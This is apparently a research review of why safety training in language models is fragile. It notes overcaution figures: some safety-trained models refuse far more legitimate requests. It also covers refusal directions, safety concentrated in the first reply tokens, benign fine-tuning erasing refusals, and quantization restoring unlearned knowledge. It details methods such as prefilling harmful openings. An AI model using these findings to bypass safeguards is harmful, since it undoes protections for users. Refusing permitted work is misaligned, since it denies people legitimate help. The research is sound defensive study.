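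However, high overlap between activations doesn't rule out a refusal direction. Suppose activations on math prompts vary along 99 directions, and activations on harmful prompts vary along the same 99 and one more. The overlap is 99/99, or 1, even though the extra direction could distinguish the two sets. The method also favors directions with high variance, but a feature with very little variance can control behavior. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that refusal in a particular model can be highly sensitive to some directions, but they reject the stronger claim that a stable subspace contains only safety.

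### The first few tokens

Safety training also seems to act on a small part of each reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured this with per-token KL divergence. At each position in a reply, they compared the chat model's probabilities for the next token, p, with the base model's, q:

KL = Σ p(v) ln [p(v) / q(v)]

The sum covers every possible next token v, and the result is 0 if the two models agree exactly.

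Suppose there are only two possible first tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. The base model gives the refusal a probability of 10%, and the chat model gives it 99%. Then

KL = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.90) ≈ 2.22

Now suppose a harmful answer is already under way, and the base model gives a 5% chance of breaking off at the next token while the chat model gives 10%. The same calculation yields about 0.02, less than a hundredth of the value in the first case. If five tokens in a 100-token reply resemble the first case and the other 95 resemble the second, those five account for about 85% of the total.

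Qi and colleagues calculated the divergence between the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B along harmful answers to 330 requests. The versions differed mainly over the first few tokens. The chat models' refusals were also highly uniform. For example, Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize."

The opening of a reply could determine the rest even without safety training. Starting the base Llama 2 model's reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1%, and the same opening cut it from 85.4% to 1.0% in base Gemma. Pretraining had already taught these models how to continue a refusal, so safety training could succeed largely by changing how replies begin. This left the Llama 2 chat model vulnerable when a reply had already begun with harmful text. It gave a harmful reply in 42.1% of cases after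 five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% after 40 tokens.

*SafeSteer* (2026) reports that the safety behavior of a later model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is also concentrated in the first few output tokens.

Part of the pattern may be common to all chat training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) counted tokens that a base model favored more than a chat model did. After harmful openings, the count fell from 45 at the start of the reply to 35 later. On harmless instructions, the count was lower throughout but also fell, from 30 to 25. The chat model was Llama 3 and the base model was Llama 3.1, so some of the difference between them may come from the change of version.

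Refusal may also depend partly on a small part of the vocabulary. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) identified 50 tokens, including "I," "cannot" and "but," that Qwen's chat model favored more than its base model when responding to harmful questions. Making these tokens more likely reduced the rate of harmful replies from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Preventing the model from using the 50 tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%, so most of its safe behavior did not depend on them.

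### Why training changes the opening most

Bach and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to how language models train on sequences. They argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they have less preceding context and influence everything that follows, while the training signal for later tokens becomes diluted. Qi and colleagues measured larger gradients on early tokens, but they did so while fine-tuning a chat model on harmful answers. The chat model assigned very low probability to the openings of those answers, so the large gradients could be a result of shallow alignment as well as a cause.

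A simpler explanation is that the first word of a refusal is harder to predict than later ones. When a model is trained to predict a token to which it gives probability p, the gradient on that token's score has size 1 − p. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 10% and a later word 95%, because the refusal has already begun, the gradients are 0.9 and 0.05. The first word's gradient is 18 times as large, regardless of its position.

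The training examples add to the effect because, as Qi and colleagues point out, people rarely write replies that start to give harmful help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it is rarely rewarded or penalized for what it does there.

### Moving the decision past the opening

Qi and colleagues supplied the missing examples by training Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 replies that begin with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then turn into a refusal. They also trained it on ordinary instructions to preserve its other abilities. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies in four tests.

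| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial text added to the request | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Since a few hundred suitable examples changed later behavior this much, weak gradients at late positions can't permanently prevent training from changing it.

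Bach and colleagues instead applied a penalty throughout the reply to tokens that the base model favored. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced harmful completions after a four-token opening from 47.5% to 0.2%. It also raised KL divergence from about 1.8 to 10 at the start of the reply and from 0.5 to 6 later. But the penalty pushes the two models apart by design, so a high KL value alone is not evidence of safety. Building the penalty into training reduced successful attacks by 48–98% across Llama and Qwen models.

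In models that reason before answering, safety training can change the whole response, but mainly on safety questions. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained models to reason about safety and found that KL stayed high throughout the reasoning and final answer on safety questions but low on general ones. The low KL on general questions makes this better evidence than high KL on safety questions alone, because it shows that the model hadn't changed everywhere.

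*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the decision to comply or refuse in one short span of text but trained it explicitly. The models first assess the user's intent, then write the decision, and only then reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewarded the correct decision on the last turn of a conversation. The table compares the original models with those trained this way on harmful multi-turn conversations and on XSB, which tests whether models refuse legitimate requests.

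| Model | Safe replies, before | Safe replies, after | Legitimate requests refused, before | Legitimate requests refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 90.4% | 30.0% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.1% | 93.4% | 15.6% | 56.8% |

For Llama, using the format without training raised safe replies only to 66.3%, so most of the improvement came from learning to make the decision. The trained model diverged from the original mainly in the assessment. Changing a few decisive tokens can therefore make a model's behavior much safer, although these models also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

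### The comparison with pretrained concepts

Many comparable features from pretraining are no less compact than refusal, so refusal's compactness is little evidence that behaviors learned late are represented more weakly. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* cites earlier work that found directions for truth, sentiment, humor, topic and the language of a text. Steering along such directions can also change a model's output. A yes-or-no feature needs only one direction, so it seems unremarkable that refusal has one.

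Behaviors learned in pretraining also depend on a reply's opening words. The base models continued a refusal once it had begun, and a model that has begun a reply in French will usually continue in French. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so the first few tokens can shape the rest of a reply even when the model encodes the underlying feature strongly.

The weight studies lack a comparable control. Wei and colleagues note that their method could apply to other behaviors, but they used it only for safety and general usefulness. Without the same measurement for, say, writing in French, we can't tell whether 3% is unusually small. Ponkshe and colleagues did compare safety with math, but their math update also came from fine-tuning a finished model, so both updates were late.

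None of these experiments compares refusal with a pretraining feature that was equally common in the training data, so refusal might look weaker than language or sentiment only because the model saw fewer examples of it.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies of evaluation and safety. According to some accounts, safety training changes a model's output more than its representations. The review describes these accounts as hypotheses tied to particular models and interventions, and treats the question as unsettled.

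A fair test would use a model with public training data and compare refusal with a feature that is about as hard to compute and appears about as often in pretraining as refusal does in post-training. Researchers could count the independent directions that control each behavior and the weights that only that behavior needs. Ideally, they would also train a second model on the two sets of examples in the opposite order. If refusal were weaker only when it was learned last, timing would be the likely cause.

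## Why can a little further training undo a late-instilled behavior?

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it answer many harmful requests it used to refuse. One proposed cause is elasticity, a tendency to return toward the pretraining distribution because pretraining used far more data than safety training. This theory depends on the amount of data, not the order, so it would apply equally to a small dataset that came first. Several later experiments better fit the explanation that new training pushes all of a model's replies in one direction, which outweighs the tendency to refuse without erasing it.

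### Harmless training, fewer refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat on ordinary datasets. Two of these, Alpaca and Dolly, contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and the third, LLaVA-Instruct, contains questions about images. After training each model for one pass through the data, they gave it 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies with the worst rating.

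| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Mixing 250 safety examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%, but 1,000 examples did no better. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models may have become less safe because they were forgetting their safety training, or because training them to be more helpful worked against being harmless.

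Newer open models have the same problem. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on Alpaca examples. They measured how often the models gave unsafe replies to harmful requests and how well the models scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model and method | Unsafe replies: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
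|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

Extra safety training beforehand gave limited protection. After training on about 10,000 more refusal examples, both models started at 0% unsafe replies, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the rate to 59.6% in Llama and 67.5% in Qwen. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on math problems also substantially reduced safety in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than harmful data did.

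### Do models lose refusals faster than other abilities?

Guo and colleagues conclude that refusal is much more fragile than general ability, but their Llama results only partly support this. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so training all of Llama's weights on 100 examples erased about 31% of its advantage over guessing, and training on 5,000 erased 93%. By then Llama had lost much more than its safety training. Qwen's results are better evidence, because after 100 examples it lost only 9% of its advantage on MMLU while its unsafe replies rose from 7% to 64%. LoRA training on 5,000 examples also affected Llama selectively, since it lost three points on MMLU but gave unsafe replies to 45% of harmful requests.

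General knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, so this comparison can't separate lateness from other differences. In an experiment that comes closer to doing so, the researchers fine-tuned separate copies of the models on a knowledge task based on news articles, then trained them on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Qwen's score on the news task rose from 32.1 to 39.4, then fell to 37.9, so it kept about 80% of the gain. It lost most of the extra refusals, even though it had learned them no later than the news material.

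Llama gained only 1.6 points from the news training and then lost 6.4, so its result can't show whether knowledge learned late survives. The Qwen result is based on a small gain, but it suggests that learning something late isn't enough to make it fragile.

### Elasticity: training as compression

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains the fragility of late-instilled behaviors by treating a language model as a text compressor. If a model gives the next token a probability p, an ideal code can store that token in −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one-half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one-tenth takes about 3.3 bits. Training a model to predict text better is therefore the same as training it to compress text into fewer bits.

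The theory represents each dataset as a tree of possible token sequences, with every branch weighted by its frequency. A model can reproduce the tree only to a limited depth, which increases with the model's size. If it compresses several datasets together, its probability for a sequence is an average weighted by their sizes:

p = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here n₁ is the amount of pretraining data, n₂ is the amount of alignment data and n₃ is the amount of data in a later disturbance, such as further fine-tuning. The frequencies of the sequence in the three datasets are p₁, p₂ and p₃.

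The compression rate γ of a dataset is the average code length per token when the model encodes that dataset using p. Because some datasets are inherently harder to compress, Ji and colleagues define a normalized rate:

N = log M − γ

M is the number of complete branches in the dataset's tree, so log M is the code length if every branch were equally likely.

The theorem concerns a small disturbance. Let l = n₃/n₂, which is much less than 1, and let k = n₁/n₂, which is much more than 1. As l increases, the normalized rates for pretraining (N₁) and alignment (N₂) change as follows:

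dN₂/dl = Θ(k · dN₁/dl)

The symbol Θ means that the two sides are equal up to a bounded constant factor. With 3 trillion pretraining tokens and 300 million alignment tokens, k is 10,000. The disturbance therefore changes the alignment rate 10,000 times as much as the pretraining rate, up to that constant factor.

Ji and colleagues compare pretraining and alignment to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the softer one stretches more. If the pretraining spring is 10,000 times as stiff, a force that stretches it by 1 millimeter stretches the alignment spring by 10 meters.

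### The theorem depends on size, not order

The formulas don't include the order of training, so every term would be the same if the alignment data had come before the pretraining data. By this theory, a topic covered by only 300 million tokens of pretraining text should be as fragile as a behavior trained on 300 million tokens of alignment data. Late behaviors are usually trained on little data, so the theory might explain why they are fragile, but it isn't evidence that lateness itself matters.

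The theorem also doesn't explain how much a model loses. In the proof, the change for alignment data is proportional to l/k, and the change for pretraining data is proportional to l/k². If the disturbance contains 3 million tokens, l is 0.01, and these quantities are one in a million and one in ten billion. The second is 10,000 times smaller, as the theorem requires, but the first is also tiny. The formula gives no reason to expect that 100 examples could remove most refusals.

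This is probably because the theorem assumes the model compresses all three datasets together. In actual fine-tuning, the model trains only on the new data, so a few examples can have a large effect even if they are a tiny fraction of all its training data.

The sign in the theorem also conflicts with the paper's text, which treats a higher N as worse. N rises for both datasets in the theorem, and by the definition of N this means a shorter code and a better fit. The fit to the alignment data can improve in this model if the pretraining text predicts that data badly, because adding a third, unrelated dataset then makes the mixture less lopsided and can slightly shorten the code. The theorem therefore supports a difference in the size of the two changes better than it supports the claim that alignment gets worse.

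The proof also assumes that sequence frequencies in every dataset follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few sequences are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the theory's main limitation. It seems especially doubtful for refusals, which are far more uniform than web text.

### Experiments on resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment. The first tested "resistance," the idea that a model moves back toward its original behavior more easily than it moves away. They fine-tuned base models on three datasets and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. Each checkpoint then answered new prompts. The researchers trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones (backward) and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones (forward). They then compared the training losses. The table shows four of the 27 comparisons.

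| Model and data | Checkpoints | Backward loss | Forward loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 1 and 2 | 0.1589 | 0.2018 |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 2 and 3 | 0.2268 | 0.3229 |
| Llama 2 13B, safety data | 2 and 3 | 0.2320 | 0.2327 |
| Llama 2 7B, TruthfulQA | 2 and 3 | 0.1719 | 0.1721 |

Backward training had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.1% and 30%. But the two directions used different text, because each trained on answers written by its target checkpoint. Suppose the second checkpoint writes more varied answers than the first, so that even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.20 on its answers and 0.16 on the first checkpoint's. Backward training would then have a lower loss even if both directions were equally easy. Ruling this out would require subtracting each checkpoint's loss on its own answers. All three checkpoints also came from fine-tuning, so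 none of the comparisons measures a return to the pretrained model.

The second kind of experiment tested "rebound," the idea that a more thoroughly aligned model reverts faster. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one behavior, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. The opposing behaviors were positive and negative film reviews in one task and safe and unsafe replies in another. Models trained on more examples of the first behavior started the second stage with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model nearing its pretraining distribution.

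The initial decline was also faster in larger Qwen models (within a range of 0.5 to 7 billion weights) and in versions of the small model TinyLlama with more pretraining (within a range of 2 to 3 trillion tokens). Preference training produced similar results. Reversing the film-review task, with negative reviews first and positive ones second, did too, which suggests that the effect is not specific to safety.

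These results don't follow from the theorem. It gives the change for alignment data as l/k, which equals n₃/n₁. The amount of alignment data cancels out, so adding more shouldn't affect the loss, and doubling the pretraining data should halve it. In the experiments, the loss was larger or faster with more of either kind of data.

Faster learning could explain some of the pattern. A larger or better-trained model may learn more from each example and so pick up the opposite behavior sooner, without anything pulling it back. Faster learning doesn't explain as easily why models with more of the first training ended lower. Perhaps that training taught them to distinguish the two behaviors more clearly, which made switching between them easier, but the experiments don't test this.

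### Losing access without losing knowledge

A model can also fail at an old task because new training has changed how it uses its knowledge. Zheng, Cai and colleagues studied this with invented biographies in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). They trained a model on facts about 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. In the first 150 steps of that last stage, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

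To check whether the model still had the facts, the researchers briefly retrained copies of it on questions about half of the original people and tested those copies on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies saved in the first 150 steps and was still 96% for copies from the end of training. The retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, so the model must have retained those facts.

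In this experiment, the model lost the ability to answer questions, which it had learned late, but kept facts from the first stage. The first stage's starting learning rate was 200 times the second stage's, so larger updates, rather than the order of training, may explain why the facts lasted. One general skill may also be easier to disrupt than 100,000 separate facts.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) removed the difference in timing by training a transformer on two sets of biographies, A and B, in a single stage. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose facts overlapped only with B in the relevant respects. Recall of A collapsed, while recall of B barely changed at first. As fine-tuning continued, recall of A partly recovered, although A never reappeared in the data, and later it slowly declined again. The model had learned both sets in the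 same stage, so the difference in recall came from how each set related to the new data.

The researchers reproduced this in a small network that stores each fact as a link between a key (the person) and a value (the answer). Each key is a vector of the form

key = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e

where μ is a part that all keys share, e is specific to one fact, and α sets how much they have in common. If all the new answers come from one region of the vocabulary, learning them pushes the shared part toward that region, and this moves the network's response to every old key too. The speed of the shift is proportional to α.

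Suppose the network gives the right answer to an old question a score of 5, other answers in the same region at most 3, and the best answer in the new region 2. If the shift adds 4 to every answer in the new region, the best of them scores 6 and outranks the right answer. The right answer still ranks first in its own region, so undoing the shift puts it back on top.

Recovering old facts without the old data depends on normalization, a step in every transformer that rescales each activation to a fixed length. As the shift shared across facts grows, the part of the rescaled activation that identifies a particular fact shrinks. This eventually hurts the new facts too, so further training reduces the shift, and the model can recall the old facts again. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the slow, lasting loss. Palit and colleagues restored old facts in a pretrained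 language model by removing a single direction from each weight update.

### Does this happen to refusals?

Palit and colleagues studied facts, but their mechanism could also apply to refusals. Harmless fine-tuning data consists almost entirely of helpful answers, so training on it strengthens the model's tendency to answer. If this extends to harmful requests, the tendency to answer could outweigh the tendency to refuse, even though the model still represents those requests as harmful.

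Guo and colleagues found signs of this in Llama 3.1. They converted the activations at each layer into scores for words that typically begin refusals and words that begin helpful answers. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but the answer scores rose earlier and ended higher. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuning suppressed refusals in audio models but preserved their detection of harm.

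Refusals can also come back quickly. Zheng and colleagues reduced Llama 2 7B Chat's safety score from 100% to 0% by training it on ten examples, then raised it to about 99% by training it on ten refusals. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought unsafe replies back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless ones.

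Quick recovery doesn't prove that the original safety training survived. Base models already refuse some harmful requests, and a few examples might be enough to teach them to refuse most others. To measure what remains of the earlier training, researchers would have to give a base model the same ten examples and compare the results.

Another test has a similar problem. Guo and colleagues started each reply with an apology, which reduced unsafe replies from 59.6% to 2.1% in a fine-tuned Llama model with extra safety training. But experiments on shallow alignment showed that base models also tend to continue a refusal once it has begun, so this ability could come entirely from pretraining.

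### Overlapping gradients

New training could also damage refusals directly if the gradients of some harmless examples happen to point in directions that weaken refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring (2026)* distinguishes explanations based on the data, such as similarity between the fine-tuning and safety examples, from those based on the model, such as elasticity.

Guo and colleagues tested the role of gradients by fine-tuning models on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. One way they selected examples was to compare each example's gradient with the gradient from harmful training data. After fine-tuning on these examples, the standard Llama model gave unsafe replies in 52.7% of cases, compared with 66.7% for examples selected by a second method and 76.2% for random examples. For the model with about 10,000 extra refusal examples, the second method led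 to more unsafe replies than random selection (70.6% compared with 63.4%). Conflicting gradients therefore seem to make the damage worse in most cases, but removing the most obvious conflicts doesn't prevent it.

### Curvature of the loss surface

An update that initially avoids the weights important for safety may still affect them later. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, describe how this could happen. For a small weight change Δθ, they approximate the loss of a skill as

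½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to changes in each direction. If only a few directions have a large effect, random updates should mostly miss them. With 100 sensitive directions among 3 billion weights, an average of only one part in 30 million of a random update's squared length would lie along them.

Fine-tuning updates are not random, however, and the gradient changes as the weights move. A model with two weights, x and y, is enough to show the effect. Let safety depend only on y, and let the new task have the loss

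L = −x − cxy

At the starting point, x = y = 0, the gradient has no component along y. Training first increases x at a rate of about 1, so after time t, x is about t. As x grows, the gradient gains a component cx along y, so y grows to about ct²/2. If the safety loss is ½λy², it grows to about λc²t⁴/8. This loss is negligible at first, but each doubling of training time multiplies it by 16.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this fourth-power law for the early part of training. It holds only if the sensitive directions are few and steep and if the new task's loss curves toward them. The proof doesn't require the skill to have been learned late, so a pretrained skill with the same geometry would be just as fragile.

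Their experiments tested only part of the theory. In Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, they confirmed that a few directions dominate the Fisher matrix for safe replies. They also calculated how much each finished fine-tuning update overlapped with those directions. When they trained all the weights, datasets that made the models more harmful generally produced updates with more overlap, with one exception. With LoRA, they found no clear relationship. They didn't measure the curvature that is supposed to steer training toward the sensitive directions, because the calculation required too much compute.

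Guo and colleagues propose a related explanation, that harmless fine-tuning makes the model's last layers more sensitive. For refusals, the largest Fisher value in part of the final layer rose by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for a science question task. But this rise could be a result of losing refusals as well as a cause. The Fisher value depends on the square of the gradient, which grows as the model becomes less sure of the correct token. Lowering that token's probability from 0.99 to 0.9 would multiply the squared gradient with respect to its logit by 100, even if nothing else in the network changed.

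Copying the final layer's activation from the original model into the fine-tuned one also restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But that activation determines the next token almost by itself, so copying it would restore the preference even if the damage had started in an earlier layer.

### Selecting examples by gradient size

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested whether the examples with the largest gradients do the most damage to safety alignment. They fine-tuned models on 3,000 of the 15,000 examples in Dolly, choosing those with the largest gradients, those with gradients closest to the median size, or a random set. They measured how often the models gave unsafe replies to harmful requests, and the KL divergence between their output probabilities and those of the pretrained and aligned models.

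| Model | Examples | Unsafe replies | KL from pretrained model | KL from aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Large gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Median gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Large gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Median gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

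Before fine-tuning, Qwen gave unsafe replies 2.1% of the time and Llama 3.2% of the time. Fine-tuning on examples with large gradients moved both models further from the aligned model and closer to the pretrained one, as elasticity predicts. This is more direct evidence of a return toward pretraining than the rebound experiments provide.

The evidence from the weights is weaker. Bach and colleagues compared each example's gradient with the direction from the aligned weights to the pretrained weights. In parts of the final layer, larger gradients had a slightly more positive similarity to that direction, which they interpret as a push back toward pretraining. But training moves weights against the gradient, so under their definitions a positive similarity means a step away from the pretrained weights.

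The examples with large gradients also had shorter answers, averaging 11.5 tokens compared with 54.6 for those near the median, and many came from tasks that call for a label or a short fact. The aligned model tends to write longer answers, so it gave these replies a low probability. Large gradients may therefore indicate how much the model's output has to change. Shenfeld and colleagues had earlier found that the size of this change predicts forgetting well, so the forgetting may not require any special pull toward pretraining.

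Short answers also concentrate training on the opening of a reply, where safety training has its largest effect. The first five tokens make up 43% of an 11.5-token answer but 9% of a 54.6-token one. If training gives every answer equal weight, short answers will change the opening much more than long ones will.

Selecting examples helps whichever explanation is right. Bach and colleagues trained three models on four tasks in a row: general instructions, math, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows unsafe replies averaged over the four stages.

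| Model | All examples | Random selection | Median gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

Llama performed the tasks about as well as when trained on all examples, and the two Qwen models did slightly better. Limiting the size of large gradients without removing the examples helped much less, and 31.2% of Qwen 2.5's replies were still unsafe. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was safer still, with 3.0% to 13.3% of replies unsafe, but it lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The method needs no refusal examples, but calculating the gradients increases computation by 51%. Llama's unsafe reply rate of 18.3% was also still several times its rate before fine-tuning.

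## Why does unlearned knowledge come back?

Unlearning means training or editing a finished model to remove particular knowledge, such as private data, copyrighted text or facts that could help someone build a weapon. It is a form of late training, usually applied to knowledge from pretraining. If models represent late changes weakly and pretrained knowledge strongly, unlearned knowledge should return easily, and facts taught in fine-tuning should be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Both predictions hold in most experiments. But most unlearning methods only train a model to stop showing what it knows, which explains much of why the knowledge returns easily, regardless of the order of training.

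### How unlearning works

The most direct unlearning methods reverse ordinary training. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the text that the model should forget. That loss has no upper limit, and the damage spreads to other knowledge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that gradient ascent alone also reduced scores to zero on related material that the model should have retained. To limit this damage, gradient difference minimizes −L₁ + αL₂, where L₁ is the loss on the text to forget, L₂ is the loss on text to retain and α sets the balance. Negative preference optimization (NPO) instead weakens the gradient as forgetting proceeds. If r is a passage's probability divided by its original probability, the gradient is 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ) times as large as in gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, this factor falls from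 1 to 0.18 by the time the passage is ten billion times less probable.

A second family of unlearning methods scrambles internal representations. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains chosen layers so that text on the unwanted topic produces activations pointing in a random direction, while other text produces the same activations as before. Circuit breaking is similar, but makes the activations for unwanted text perpendicular to the original ones.

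The third approach edits weights directly. A method called MANU prunes the components most associated with the target knowledge. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu et al., 2026) tested it on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. The model's accuracy at classifying the concepts to be forgotten fell from 89% to 50% on new images, but its accuracy on concepts it should have kept also fell, from 87% to 76%.

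### Facts that return without being retaught

A model that no longer answers a question may still contain the answer. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is gone only if the unlearned weights would have been the same, apart from randomness in training, had the other year been correct. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y must be zero:

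I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a retraining test. They collected facts that are very hard to infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divided questions about them into five groups of 157. After unlearning all five groups, they retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. As in Zheng and colleagues' experiment with biographies, any facts that returned must have remained in the weights.

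They used gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to make Llama 3 8B unlearn historical dates, general knowledge and hazardous knowledge from pretraining. Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for every method when they limited the loss of accuracy on other material to 5%. This rate slightly overstates recovery because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 80% on four-choice questions and the unlearned one 70.4%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have 83% of the original's advantage over guessing.

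Retraining restored most of the historical dates even after more aggressive RMU had reduced accuracy on the retained material to 25%.

Deeb and Roger also checked that their test can detect knowledge known to be present. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the layers that had learned the birthdays did not change during unlearning. Accuracy on the target birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays quickly brought it back to 83%.

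A later result suggests that the 5% allowance may be part of the problem. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) applied the same fine-tuning after each of 50 unlearning runs. Forgetting that occurred before a run began to disrupt other abilities survived the fine-tuning, while later forgetting was usually reversible. Robustness could collapse after a disruption of only 0.1%. If this holds for other methods, late training can remove knowledge durably when it is precise enough, and the failures in Deeb and Roger's experiments reflect crude methods more than a general weakness of late training.

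### Rounding restores what unlearning hid

Unlearned knowledge can return without further training. Developers often compress a model by quantization, which rounds its weights to a small set of values. Zhang and colleagues quantized models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter novels. When the unlearning method was designed to protect other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the target knowledge before quantization and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. The table shows how closely models reproduced passages from the novels, with 100 meaning an exact copy.

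| Model | Before rounding | After 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Not trained on the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on retained text | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changed outputs | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO, with training on retained text | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| NPO, with a penalty for changed outputs | 12.4 | 70.9 |

Rounding can erase the small weight changes made by unlearning, which is similar to the explanation for sparse updates in reinforcement learning. If the largest weight in a group is 200, 4-bit rounding uses steps of 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5, both values round to zero and the change is lost. With 8 bits, the steps are about 1.6, which is small enough to preserve that change, and 8-bit rounding restored little of the unlearned knowledge.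 *ReLearn* (2025) found a smaller effect from switching between two 16-bit formats, which reduced a measure of forgetting by 9.7% for gradient ascent and 18.2% for NPO.

However, small late updates don't always vanish. The models had also learned the novels late, through fine-tuning that used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data as the unlearning. Rounding preserved most of what the models had learned from fine-tuning but erased most of the unlearning. Neither lateness nor the size of each training step can explain that difference. A more likely reason is that the unlearning had a second objective, preserving other abilities, which kept the weights near their starting point.

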